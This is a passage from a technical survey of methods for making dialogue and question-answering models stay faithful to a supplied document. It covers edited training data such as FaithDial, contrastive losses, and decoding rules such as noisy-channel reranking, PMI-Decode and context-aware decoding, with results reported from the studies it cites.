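Copying from the document can replace document neglect with neglect of the user's question, yet it passes nearly every test of grounding. The document supports any sentence taken from it, so the reply passes both AIS and an entailment classifier, and its word overlap with the document is close to perfect. It also passes the document-swap test, since a model that copies will write something different for every document. But the model may write the same reply whatever the user asks. To detect this, an evaluation has to change the question as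 well as the document, or ask people whether the reply answers the question.

Control tokens also made T5 less responsive, as they had GPT-2. In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri and colleagues had human judges rate replies from T5 trained on Wizard. The tokens lowered the share of replies with unsupported content from 55.8% to 44.2%, but they also lowered the cooperativeness of the supported replies from 2.97 to 1.97 on a scale from 1 to 4.

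On CMU_DoG and Topical-Chat, the tokens reduced unsupported content only to about the human rate. The audit doesn't explain why they worked less well there, but document length may be a factor. A passage of 200 or 300 words contains so many common words that almost any reply overlaps with it, so the overlap token is a weaker sign that a reply is grounded. The audit also found that the unsupported replies changed from mostly opinions and experiences to mostly statements of fact. Invented facts are harder for users to spot than invented opinions or experiences, such as a chatbot's claim to love photography.

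### Rewriting the replies

Dziri and colleagues then tried to correct the data itself. They hired ten crowdworkers to edit conversations from Wizard. The workers had to imagine the wizard as a bot that knows only the document.

1. They decided whether the reply contained anything that the document did not support. If so, they removed it and put supported information in its place.
2. If the document could not answer the user, they made the wizard admit this and offer something relevant from the document.
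3. They added information from the document to generic replies such as "That's nice", and reworded supported replies that didn't fit the conversation.
4. If the user's next message no longer made sense, they edited that too.

The workers had to paraphrase the document rather than copy from it, and automatic checks enforced this rule. The rule addresses the main weakness of the control tokens, which is that they reward word overlap.

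In the edited conversation about surfing, the wizard no longer says it loves the sport. It explains that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, sympathises with the user's fear of sharks, and describes how a surfer rides a wave to the shore. The worker also changed the user's next message, which had been about sharks in the Gulf of Mexico, to ask whether there are any waves outside the ocean, the topic of the next document. Real users can't see the document and are less likely to ask about its contents, so edited conversations like this may be easier than real ones.

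The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the user's messages. The resulting dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 conversations. Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% of the replies in Wizard.

The edits also supplied training data for a critic, a classifier that decides whether a document supports a reply. The data consist of 14,000 unsupported replies from Wizard and 20,000 supported ones, most of them edited. The critic was right in 71.6% of cases on the BEGIN benchmark, which was not part of its training data, compared with 61.1% for a classifier trained on a general entailment dataset.

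The critic's scores exaggerate FaithDial's success. It flagged as unsupported 46.5% of replies from a T5 trained on Wizard and 4.3% from one trained on FaithDial, a reduction of more than 90%. Human judges found a reduction of less than 60%. All the unsupported examples used to train the critic came from the original wizards, and most of the supported ones came from the ten editors, so it may partly have learned to recognise the editors' style, which a model trained on their replies would share.

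The human result is still a large improvement, and unlike the control tokens it did not make the conversation worse. The judges rated supported replies on three further qualities, from 1 to 4. The figures for T5 with control tokens show that clean data did not remove their drawback:

| Training of T5 | Unsupported content | Cooperative | Engaging | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
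| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| FaithDial, with control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| FaithDial, with contrastive loss | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 | 2.92 |

However, about 6% of the replies in FaithDial contain unsupported content, and T5 trained on FaithDial produced such content about four times as often. Different judges assessed the two sets of replies, but a gap this large suggests that ungrounded training replies are not the only cause of ungrounded output.

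The gains carried over to datasets that the workers had not edited. On Topical-Chat, T5 trained on FaithDial had unsupported content in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on Topical-Chat itself. On CMU_DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. On these datasets, however, cooperativeness fell, from 3.53 to 3.07 on Topical-Chat and from 3.43 to 3.29 on CMU_DoG, and replies on Topical-Chat became less engaging.

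Models trained on FaithDial also learned to abstain. In a sample of 45 of its conversations, nearly half contained a message that the document couldn't answer. On 200 such questions, a T5 trained on FaithDial with a contrastive loss responded appropriately 83.2% of the time. A T5 trained on Wizard, with the worst-fitting examples dropped, did so 33.3% of the time. The two models also had different losses, so the edited data may not account for the whole difference.

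The main drawback is the labour required. The workers earned about $17 an hour, needed tests and daily supervision, and covered less than half of the eligible training conversations before the budget ran out. In the edited replies, the wizard also has no tastes or memories of its own. That suits an assistant, which has no personal history to talk about, but it rules out some of the small talk that people in the original datasets enjoyed.

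### Training against the wrong reply

The contrastive loss in the last row of the table uses unsupported replies alongside the supported one. It has the same form as the loss Krishna and colleagues used for their retriever, but the conversation and document replace the question, the supported reply replaces its answer, and up to eight unsupported replies replace the other answers. To produce some of the unsupported replies, Dziri and colleagues replaced names or verbs in the document and had a model answer from the altered version. This builds something like the document-swap test into training, since the model has to distinguish replies that fit the document from replies that would fit a slightly different one.

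*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applied a related idea, MixCL, to models that answer without a document. In a pilot study, three experts labelled 200 replies that BART had generated for Wizard conversations. They judged 24% false and another 27% irrelevant, such as a history of football in answer to a question about the number of teams in the NFL. The combined 51% is not comparable with the audit's figure, because true statements counted as acceptable here even if no document supported them.

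MixCL works on parts of sentences. Suppose a correct sentence says the footballer Thierry Henry was born in Paris, and a search for similar text finds a sentence about someone born in Montreal. The software puts "Montreal" into the correct sentence. If p is the probability the model gives a word, the loss is −log p as usual for each word that belongs there, but −log(1 − p) for "Montreal". When the model gives "Montreal" a probability of 1/2, the loss for that word is one bit, and at 1/10 it is only 0.15 bits. This penalises the model directly for confusing the two places, whereas ordinary training only rewards it for predicting the right one.

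On familiar topics, human judges rated 89% of MixCL's replies factual, compared with 76% for plain BART. On unfamiliar topics the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference of five replies in a sample of 100. MixCL ran about five times as fast as leading systems that use documents, because it has no search step. But Sun and colleagues found that it did worse than the best of those systems on unfamiliar topics, probably because it lost facts during fine-tuning. MixCL improves the remembered knowledge that a model relies on when it neglects a document, but does not train the model to use the document.

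### Filtering and rewriting in 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter and rewrite training replies, but language models now do most of the editing, and grounding is only one of several aims. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists fine-tuning on fact-checked text, usually corrected versions of earlier outputs, as a current remedy. Another survey, *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), describes rewriting as a general way to improve the grammar, clarity and consistency of data. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's paper on its language model, describes using a language model to judge and filter simulated training tasks, though the aim is better use of software tools.

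The closest successor to control tokens encourages copying, unlike the editors of FaithDial. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that among six models, those that copied more from their documents made fewer unsupported statements. They generated several answers to each question, some written normally and some with heavy copying. To avoid irrelevant recitation, they discarded answers that scored badly for relevance to the question or for fluency, then trained models to prefer the copying answers among the rest. The filter matters because copying can make answers less fluent. With a small Mistral model, answers made only of reordered document sentences had an average perplexity of 47, compared with 21 for answers that the model had revised to read well.

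A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, trained on 365 examples, reached 92.8% accuracy on FaithEval questions whose documents contradict common knowledge. The best competing method reached 80.2% with 18,000 examples. But 241 of the 365 examples came from FaithEval, although Long and colleagues kept them out of the test. The competing model did better on ConFiQA, the dataset it was trained on. Both datasets also consist of single questions, where quoting the right sentence is often a good answer, so the results don't show that heavy copying would work in conversation.

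*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) fixes the mismatch between input and reply by changing the input. Its training data consist of customer reviews and the replies people wrote to them, which often contain facts missing from the review. The method extracts those facts and adds them to the model's input, so the reply is grounded without being reworded. When the system is in use, there is no human reply to extract facts from, so they have to come from another source.

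Other researchers rewrite replies to suit what the model remembers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training reply into claims and asked the base model five questions about each one, twice. They removed any claim the model could not recall consistently. FaithDial follows similar reasoning, that a reply containing facts unavailable to the model teaches it to make facts up. But this method checks facts against the model's memory, and it does not remove claims that the prompt already supplies.

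The drawback was that the model said much less. When Becker and colleagues asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen model for biographies of 500 people, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, so many users would be better off, but the percentage alone does not show how much less the model said.

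Correcting answers after the model has written them involves a similar choice between deleting claims and rewriting them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checked 7,926 claims in 916 answers and marked 3,014 for repair. Deleting all the marked claims left 64% of the text, while having a model rewrite them where possible, and checking each rewrite, left 80%.

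Most faithfulness scores miss such losses because they count only how many of an answer's claims are supported. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) also counted how many of the relevant facts the answer included, using Formula 1 and weather data for which a complete list of those facts exists. On the Formula 1 questions, the frontier model with the highest faithfulness score stated only 46% of the relevant facts, and the models' ranking changed when coverage was also scored.

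## Decoding rules that reward use of the document

Control tokens and corrected replies change what a model learns. Other methods change decoding, the rule that turns a trained model's probabilities into words. Ordinary decoding favours words that are probable given both the conversation and the document, but a word can be probable just because it fits the conversation. These methods therefore also calculate each word's probability without the document, and favour words that the document makes more likely.

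### Source words that a translation model leaves out

The idea has a precedent in machine translation, where a model can produce fluent English that omits part of the source sentence. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning that something was the current focus of a police investigation. An ordinary translation model wrote "these are present at the current police", which omits the investigation.

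The words already written help to explain such omissions. During training, the model predicts each word from the source and the correct earlier words, and the earlier words often make the next one easy to guess. After "the European", for example, "Union" is a good guess whatever the source contains. As in the loss argument for document neglect, reading the source then barely lowers the loss, so the model learns little about the source from that position. Yu and colleagues describe the input as "explained away" by the predictable output.

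Their remedy uses Bayes' rule. For a source sentence s and a translation y,

p(y | s) = p(s | y) · p(y) / p(s).

A language model supplies p(y), which is high for good English. A channel model supplies p(s | y), the probability of the source given the translation. If the translation omits the investigation, the channel model assigns a lower probability to the Chinese word for it, and the score falls. The name "noisy channel" comes from communication theory, in which a receiver recovers the original message from a distorted signal.

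This method raised the BLEU score for Chinese to English from 23.33 to 26.28. Adding the language model without the channel model left the score at 23.33. A standard attention-based translator scored 25.27, so much of the gain only made up for a weak starting point. Raters also compared headlines for 641 news sentences. They preferred the noisy-channel headline in 212 cases and the ordinary one in 135, and called the rest equally good or equally bad.

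Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with stronger models in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*. On German-to-English translation, the ordinary model scored 34.5 BLEU. Adding only a language model raised this to 36.0, adding only a channel model to 35.1, and adding both to 37.7. The combined gain of 3.2 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 2.1. Their explanation is that a language model on its own also rewards fluent text that ignores the source, and the channel model offsets this.

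### Recovering the document from the reply

Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, applied the method to conversation. With x for the reply, c for the conversation and d for the document, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | c, d) = p(d | x, c) · p(x | c) / p(d | c).

The denominator is the same for every candidate reply, so the best reply is the one with the highest p(d | x, c) · p(x | c). A response model without access to the document supplies p(x | c). The channel model supplies p(d | x, c), which estimates how likely the document's text is given the conversation and the reply.

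The response model would give GPT-2's question "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" a high score because it fits the conversation. But the question doesn't help predict the document's description of a friend request, so the channel model would give it a low score. A reply about refreshing the page would make that part of the document much easier to predict.

If all the probabilities were exact, this rule would choose the same reply as ordinary decoding. In practice the choices differ because the component models make different errors, and because Daheim and colleagues give the two factors adjustable weights:

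λ₁ log p(d | x, c) + λ₂ log p(x | c).

A larger λ₁ favours replies that reveal more of the document, and a larger λ₂ favours replies that suit the conversation.

Finding the best reply takes a lot of computation because a channel model needs a separate run for every candidate next word, while an ordinary model calculates the probabilities of all possible next words in one run. Reranking reduces the work by using an ordinary document-grounded model to generate a set of complete replies, then choosing the one with the best noisy-channel score. The ordinary model generates the set by beam search, which keeps several of the best partial replies at each step instead of one. Reranking can't help if none of these replies uses the document.

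Online decoding applies the score before the replies are complete. The ordinary model proposes the next words, and the noisy-channel score helps determine which partial replies stay in the beam. For this, the team trained the channel model on replies cut off at random points. The search can find replies that reranking would miss, but an unfinished reply contains less information about the document. In translation, Yee and colleagues found that the channel model helped much more when it was given a long stretch of the output.

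The dialogue results fit that finding, since reranking did at least as well as online decoding on every dataset. The scores below are for Q², which compares answers drawn from the reply with answers drawn from the document. In Personachat, the document is a list of five short sentences about the speaker. DSTC9 and Doc2Dial contain requests for practical information, answered from lists of frequently asked questions in DSTC9 and from government websites in Doc2Dial.

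| Q² score | Ordinary BART | Reranking | Online decoding | Control tokens | Tokens and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard, unseen topics | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Personachat | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| DSTC9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Doc2Dial | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Control tokens, which label how closely each training reply keeps to its document, usually raised the score more than the decoding rule did. Combining the two raised it further on three of these four datasets. In replies about collecting a train ticket, the ordinary model sometimes left out the requirement to show an identity card, while both methods included it.

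The large gain on Personachat is harder to interpret. Human-written replies scored only 0.26 there, lower than any model's, because someone who owns a dog doesn't mention it in every turn. The researchers also chose λ₁ and λ₂ based on Q² scores on validation data, the same data that the Personachat results come from. They collected no human ratings of faithfulness.

Part of the improvement comes from copying. With λ₂ fixed at 0.5, raising λ₁ from 0 to 1 increased Q² on Personachat from 0.34 to 0.43, but the share of the reply that also appeared in the document, in the same order, rose from 33% to 38%. That share was 25% in replies written by people and 66% in replies from the model with control tokens. The researchers thought the decoding rule's replies followed the conversation better than those from the model with control tokens.

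The method still helped when a search system picked the document, though the gain was smaller. On DSTC9, online decoding raised Q² from 0.66 to 0.69 with a search system that ranked the right document first 87% of the time.

The main drawback is speed. With a large beam, online decoding took up to ten times as much computation as ordinary decoding, though the team had not fully optimised the code. The system also has to store several models. The team hoped the response model could learn from the many conversations that have no document, but this extra data brought no consistent improvement.

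### Measuring the document's effect on the reply

The channel model turns out to be unnecessary in principle. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

log p(d | x, c) − log p(d | c) = log p(x | c, d) − log p(x | c).

The left side is how much the reply raises the probability of the document, and the right side is how much the document raises the probability of the reply. Both equal the pointwise mutual information between reply and document, given the conversation. Computing the right side requires only one model, run once with the document and once without it.

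Nandwani and colleagues use the right side as a measure of faithfulness called PMI-Faith. On BEGIN, the benchmark of human-labelled dialogue replies, it identified faithful replies with an F1 of 0.697, compared with 0.610 for Q². It found 82% of the replies that people had judged faithful, and people had judged 61% of its selections faithful. The probabilities came from the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a general language model. Other versions of BLOOM and GPT-2 models gave nearly the same results, so the measure doesn't need access to the model that wrote the reply.

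Leaving out the conversation lowered the F1 to 0.643. In one exchange about *Home Alone*, the reply described the film as a comedy but referred to it only as "it". Q², which does not use the conversation, generated the question "What is it called?" It extracted "comedy" from the reply and the film's title from the document, and wrongly counted this as a mismatch.

The critic that Dziri and colleagues had trained on their edited Wizard replies also did poorly on the other two datasets in the test, evidently because it had learned something specific to Wizard. Its F1 was 0.794 on Wizard but 0.156 on CMU_DoG and 0.039 on Topical-Chat, while PMI-Faith scored 0.771, 0.663 and 0.584 on the same three datasets.

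But a document can make a reply more likely without supporting it. DoHA's statement that Ringo Starr created Pokémon takes his name from the document, so PMI-Faith could well give it a high score. Like the removal tests, PMI-Faith also fails to detect the influence of a document that confirms what the model would have generated anyway, so an answer the document fully supports can score near zero.

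### From a measure to a decoding rule

Both the log probability of a reply and its pointwise mutual information are sums over the reply's words, so a model can use them to choose one word at a time. For each candidate word v, PMI-Decode mixes them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

(1 − α) log p(v | c, d) + α [log p(v | c, d) − log p(v | c)].

The terms in log p(v | c, d) combine, leaving

log p(v | c, d) − α log p(v | c).

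Each probability also depends on the words already written. The rule takes a word's usual score and subtracts a fraction of the score it would have had without the document.

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding. When α is 1, words are scored only by the ratio of the two probabilities, and the output becomes incoherent. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a ratio of 1,000, even though it makes no sense in the sentence. One reply produced this way began "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear Ralph".

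Nandwani and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling's cutoff, p, to the probabilities computed with the document, and let the rule choose only from the words that remain. With α at 0.5, a grammar checker found errors in 54.8% of replies when the rule could choose any word, and in 11.8% when p was 0.6. It found errors in about 7% of replies from ordinary decoding.

They tested the rule on BART models fine-tuned on three datasets. The table compares ordinary beam search with beam search using PMI-Decode. In MultiDoc2Dial, an agent answers users' questions from documents the users cannot see.

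| Dataset | Q², ordinary | Q², PMI-Decode | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, PMI-Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | 0.63 | 0.65 | 30.56 | 28.95 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.68 | 0.73 | 6.63 | 5.65 |
| FaithDial | 0.83 | 0.87 | 13.53 | 12.38 |

BLEU here compares the reply with one a person wrote, so a lower score may only mean that the reply used a different fact from the document. Six annotators rated 100 cases, half from MultiDoc2Dial and half from Topical-Chat. They judged 52% of the ordinary replies faithful on MultiDoc2Dial and 69% on Topical-Chat, and the paper reports a 15% improvement with PMI-Decode on both. Relevance rose from 72% to 75% on MultiDoc2Dial and fell from 70% to 67% on Topical-Chat. With only 50 cases each, these differences are too small to mean much. Grammar was slightly worse on both.

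PMI-Decode can keep a model from falling back on a reply that was common in its training data. In one example, a user had let their car insurance lapse while on active military duty, and the document described how to avoid a penalty. Without PMI-Decode, the model answered that it had found no relevant information, a reply that occurs about 1,800 times in the training data. With PMI-Decode, it gave the procedure, though it copied the document almost word for word.

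A stock refusal is easy to predict from the conversation, so subtracting that prediction makes the model less likely to abstain. That was correct in this case, but it could also discourage abstention when the document lacks the answer. The rule also worked poorly on greetings and goodbyes, where a document doesn't help. It requires running the model twice for every word, which can halve the number of replies a system produces in a given time.

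### Context-aware decoding

Around the time PMI-Decode appeared, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed nearly the same rule for general language models, one that requires no extra training. They call it context-aware decoding, or CAD, where "context" means the document. In their example, the document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina had won, Meta's LLaMA still answered "Two", which had been correct until 2022.

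CAD scores each word by

(1 + a) log p(v | c, d) − a log p(v | c).

Dividing by 1 + a doesn't change which word scores highest:

log p(v | c, d) − [a / (1 + a)] log p(v | c).

This is PMI-Decode with α = a / (1 + a), so a CAD weight of 1 corresponds to an α of 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 to an α of one third. Under greedy decoding, where the system always takes the highest-scoring word, CAD and PMI-Decode make the same choice, apart from PMI-Decode's restriction to likely words. If the system samples words instead, CAD's larger multiplier makes high-scoring words more likely than they are under PMI-Decode.

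The noisy-channel score also fits this pattern. Using Bayes' rule to replace p(d | x, c) turns it into

λ₁ log p(x | c, d) − (λ₁ − λ₂) log p(x | c),

plus a constant. For reranking, Daheim and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.2. With exact probabilities and no other terms in the score, this would equal an α of 0.6.

As an invented example, suppose that a question asks for a year and the model is choosing between two:

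| Year | Probability with document | Probability without | Score with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 / √0.50 = 0.64 |
| 1921 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 / √0.05 = 1.79 |

Leaving out the logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores. Ordinary greedy decoding chooses 1912. But the document made 1921 eight times as likely and 1912 slightly less likely, so the rule chooses 1921. Any α above about 0.05 would change the choice from 1912 to 1921.

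Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions that works like a document-swap test. It replaces the correct name in each document with another, so a grounded answer gives the replacement. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the document's, with a = 1.

| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, CAD | Original questions, ordinary | Original questions, CAD |
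|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA gave the document's answer almost four times as often with CAD, but still in fewer than half of cases. FLAN-T5, whose training had included Natural Questions, already followed the document well, and CAD made it slightly worse on the original questions.

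CAD also improved LLaMA's summaries of news articles. With a set to 0.5, their score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. In another test, the researchers asked for a version of "Better late than never" that ended in "early". Ordinary decoding produced "never", while CAD produced "early". CAD raised LLaMA's accuracy on such proverbs from 25.8% to 50.6%. On both the proverbs and NQ-Swap, the benefit grew with model size across models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

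### When the document is wrong or adds nothing

The calculation doesn't depend on which year is correct. If the answer is 1912 and the document contains a misprint, the same numbers make the rule choose the wrong year. NQ-Swap can't detect this because it is designed to count the document's answer as correct.

CAD can also cause errors when the document is right. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, tested it on TriviaQA quiz questions, with documents that contained the answers. CAD raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 47.8% to 77.9% on NQ-Swap but lowered it from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA.

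The subtraction can cause this when the model can answer correctly without the document, because the correct word then already has a high probability and its score is reduced the most. Suppose the correct name has a probability of 0.95 without the document and 0.90 with it, while a wrong name rises from 0.001 to 0.05. With α at 0.5, the correct name scores 0.90 / √0.95 = 0.92 and the wrong one 0.05 / √0.001 = 1.58. PMI-Decode with p at 0.6 would avoid this error, because the correct name's probability alone exceeds 0.6, so the wrong name never becomes a candidate.

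*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The document named Michael Gambon, and the model answered correctly both with and without it. CAD changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

As Shi and colleagues point out, a document that didn't change the probabilities would be harmless, because the two terms would give the usual order. Real documents nearly always shift the probabilities a little, even when they don't answer the question. Tao and Agrawal asked when the United States normalised relations with China and supplied a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978. The model correctly answered January 1, 1979 without the passage but answered 1978 with it, under both ordinary decoding and CAD.

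CAD can also distort the length of an answer. Models end a text by choosing a special stop token, and CAD scores that token like any other. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the document makes stopping slightly more likely, CAD exaggerates the change and may cut the answer short. If the document makes stopping less likely, the answer may run on.

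### Weights that change from word to word

A fixed weight treats every word alike, whether or not the document changes the model's prediction. AdaCAD sets the weight afresh at each step. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the document, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies for the Llama 3 model:

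| Decoding rule | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% |
| CAD | 77.9% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| AdaCAD | 62.3% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

AdaCAD avoided most of the damage on TriviaQA but kept only about half of the gain on NQ-Swap. For summaries, the researchers had to set a minimum weight of 0.3 because the opening words are often generic and the two distributions hardly differ there.

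A large divergence shows that the document and the model's memory disagree, but not which of them is right. Jiang and colleagues make this plain by writing CAD, AdaCAD and similar rules in one form:

q(v) ∝ p(v | c)^(1 − τ) · p(v | c, d)^τ.

When τ is 0, the model answers without the document, and when τ is 1, it uses ordinary decoding. CAD sets τ to 1 + a, so it always moves the answer further from the model's memory than ordinary decoding does. If the document is wrong and the model's memory is right, τ has to be below 1, but CAD and AdaCAD never set it that low.

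Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, can move τ in either direction. At each step, it compares the probability of the most likely word given the document with that of the most likely word without it. If the probability is higher with the document, τ goes above 1, and otherwise it goes below. The divergence determines how far τ moves from 1.

To test this, the researchers asked each model about a fact in three ways without a document. They counted the fact as known only if all three answers were right, then supplied a document with a false answer. The earlier rules kept the correct answer in fewer than 6% of cases, while the new one kept it in 16% to 33%, depending on the model. The new rule did not reduce accuracy when the document was right. But the models still followed the false document in at least two thirds of cases. Confidence is an imperfect guide because a plainly stated falsehood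 can make a model very confident.

Tao and Agrawal's method avoids mixing probabilities when possible. If the two distributions are similar and the model is confident without the document, the method ignores the document when choosing the next word. Otherwise it uses ordinary decoding with the document, switching to a CAD-like rule only if the model is uncertain.

The new method needed the fallback for only 1% to 2% of words, and removing it hardly changed the results in a small test, so most of the benefit came from choosing between the two ordinary distributions. Misleading passages still lowered accuracy. In the same test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 50% of one set of questions correctly without a document, 29% with a distracting passage and 31% with the new method.

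This method has a different aim from the earlier rules. On two of its question sets, it took about three quarters of its words from the model without the document. That can keep an answer correct when the passage is unhelpful, but an answer the passage doesn't support is still ungrounded.

Like the other rules, it requires access to the model's word probabilities, so Tao and Agrawal could not apply it to GPT-5.2, which they used through OpenAI's interface. But unhelpful passages turned some of that model's correct answers into wrong ones too.

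Some large models barely respond to CAD. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between the document's answer and the answer they learned in training. The score, out of 100, gives more credit for following the document in harder cases. On one dataset, CAD lowered the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 38.1 to 37.0 but raised that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 42.6 to 67.7.

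The paper suggests that large models rely so heavily on memorized knowledge that contrasting their predictions with and without the document changes little. The result for Qwen shows that size alone can't be the reason. In the AdaCAD tests, CAD also raised the score of a Llama 3 model of the same size on NQ-Swap from 55.7% to 81.3%, though those questions did not offer a choice of two answers.

The proposed alternative, CSKS, uses the difference between two small models' word scores. The researchers fine-tuned one small model to follow documents and the other to answer from memory, then added the difference to the large model's word scores. This raised Llama's score to 66.7 and Qwen's to 89.3. Giving the difference a negative weight makes the large model rely less on the document. The small models need training and must share the large model's vocabulary.

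### Letting the instruction set the direction

Comparing probabilities cannot show whether a user wants to know what a document says or what is true. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) use the instruction to determine this. In strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer only from the document, while in truth mode, the prompt warns that the document may be misleading and asks for the correct answer.

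Their method, intent-guided decoding, calculates the next word's probability in three ways. The user branch receives the full prompt. The context branch receives a short extract from the document and an instruction to follow it. The memory branch receives no document, and averages the results of three differently worded prompts. The method then combines them:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) · [p_context(v) / p_memory(v)]^λ.

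A positive λ favours the document and a negative one favours memory. The system calculates λ for every word in several steps.

1. It measures the divergence between the context and memory branches. If they roughly agree, λ is 0 and the user branch decides alone.
2. It starts with a 90% preference for the document in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then adjusts this towards the more confident branch.
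3. It reduces the size of λ if the extract gives the document's answer little support, or if the three memory prompts lead to different answers.

Before any of this, a filter returns the remembered answer directly if memory is clearly stronger. This requires that the memory prompts mostly give the same answer, that the memory branch scores that answer much higher than the document's, and that the user branch doesn't score the document's answer higher.

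The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3, a model with 32 billion parameters. TriviaQA had correct documents, and the other two datasets had false ones. On those two, an answer counts as correct in truth mode if it is true, and in strict mode if it matches the document.

| Dataset | Truth, ordinary | Truth, intent-guided | Strict, ordinary | Strict, intent-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.8% | 84.8% | 89.4% | 86.8% |
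| NQ-Swap | 27.0% | 71.5% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| ConflictBank | 15.0% | 50.2% | 83.2% | 87.2% |

The method improved results on the false documents in both modes, which a rule with a fixed direction could not have done. Across the five models, ordinary decoding in truth mode repeated the false document's answer in 57.9% of cases, despite the warning in the prompt. Intent-guided decoding reduced this to 22.5% and raised correct answers from 25.8% to 58.3%.

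Truth mode also lowered performance when the document was correct. On SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 94.2% to 87.8%. With a higher limit on λ, the model recovered more true answers from memory but lost more of the answers that correct documents supported. Jin and colleagues found no setting that was best for both.

The method also needs five calculations for every word, one each for the user and context branches and three for memory. Using one memory prompt instead of three would save two calculations, but in tests with Qwen2.5 it lowered accuracy on false documents in truth mode from 73.7% to 54.5%.

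## Instruction tuning and answers recalled from memory

Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of words that the model would have chosen from the question alone. Sometimes those words form a complete answer in which the model has high confidence. For example, pre-training includes many sentences about the First World War, so the question "Who did the US fight in World War I?" makes "Germany" very probable before the model has processed any document. If the document names another country, the model could give either answer.

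In the dialogue studies, the alternative to a grounded reply was mostly small talk. Here it is a specific answer recalled from memory, which is often true, so ignoring the document can seem either negligent or sensible.

Most models in everyday use have also gone through instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on requests paired with good responses. Many of the requests include a text to summarise or a passage to answer from. At first, this training makes models rely more on their documents, as one would expect.

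### Swapping the answer in the passage

NQ-Swap, one of the test sets for contrastive decoding, uses a method from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). Their software replaces every occurrence of the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one example, the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The software changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", but the model still answers "Germany".

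The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so it had already shown that it could answer them. If p_o is the share of cases in which it then gives the original answer and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

A T5 model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage per question, had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions from the training data and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training. On new questions with new answers, the ratio was only 1.5%. Most of the competing answers therefore seem to have come from fine-tuning, not from pre-training. On the first two sets of questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

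The problem got worse when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often. The model then gave the original answer more often at test time. This result supports Chen and colleagues' proposed explanation for the ELI5 system, that irrelevant paragraphs teach a model to rely on what it has memorized.

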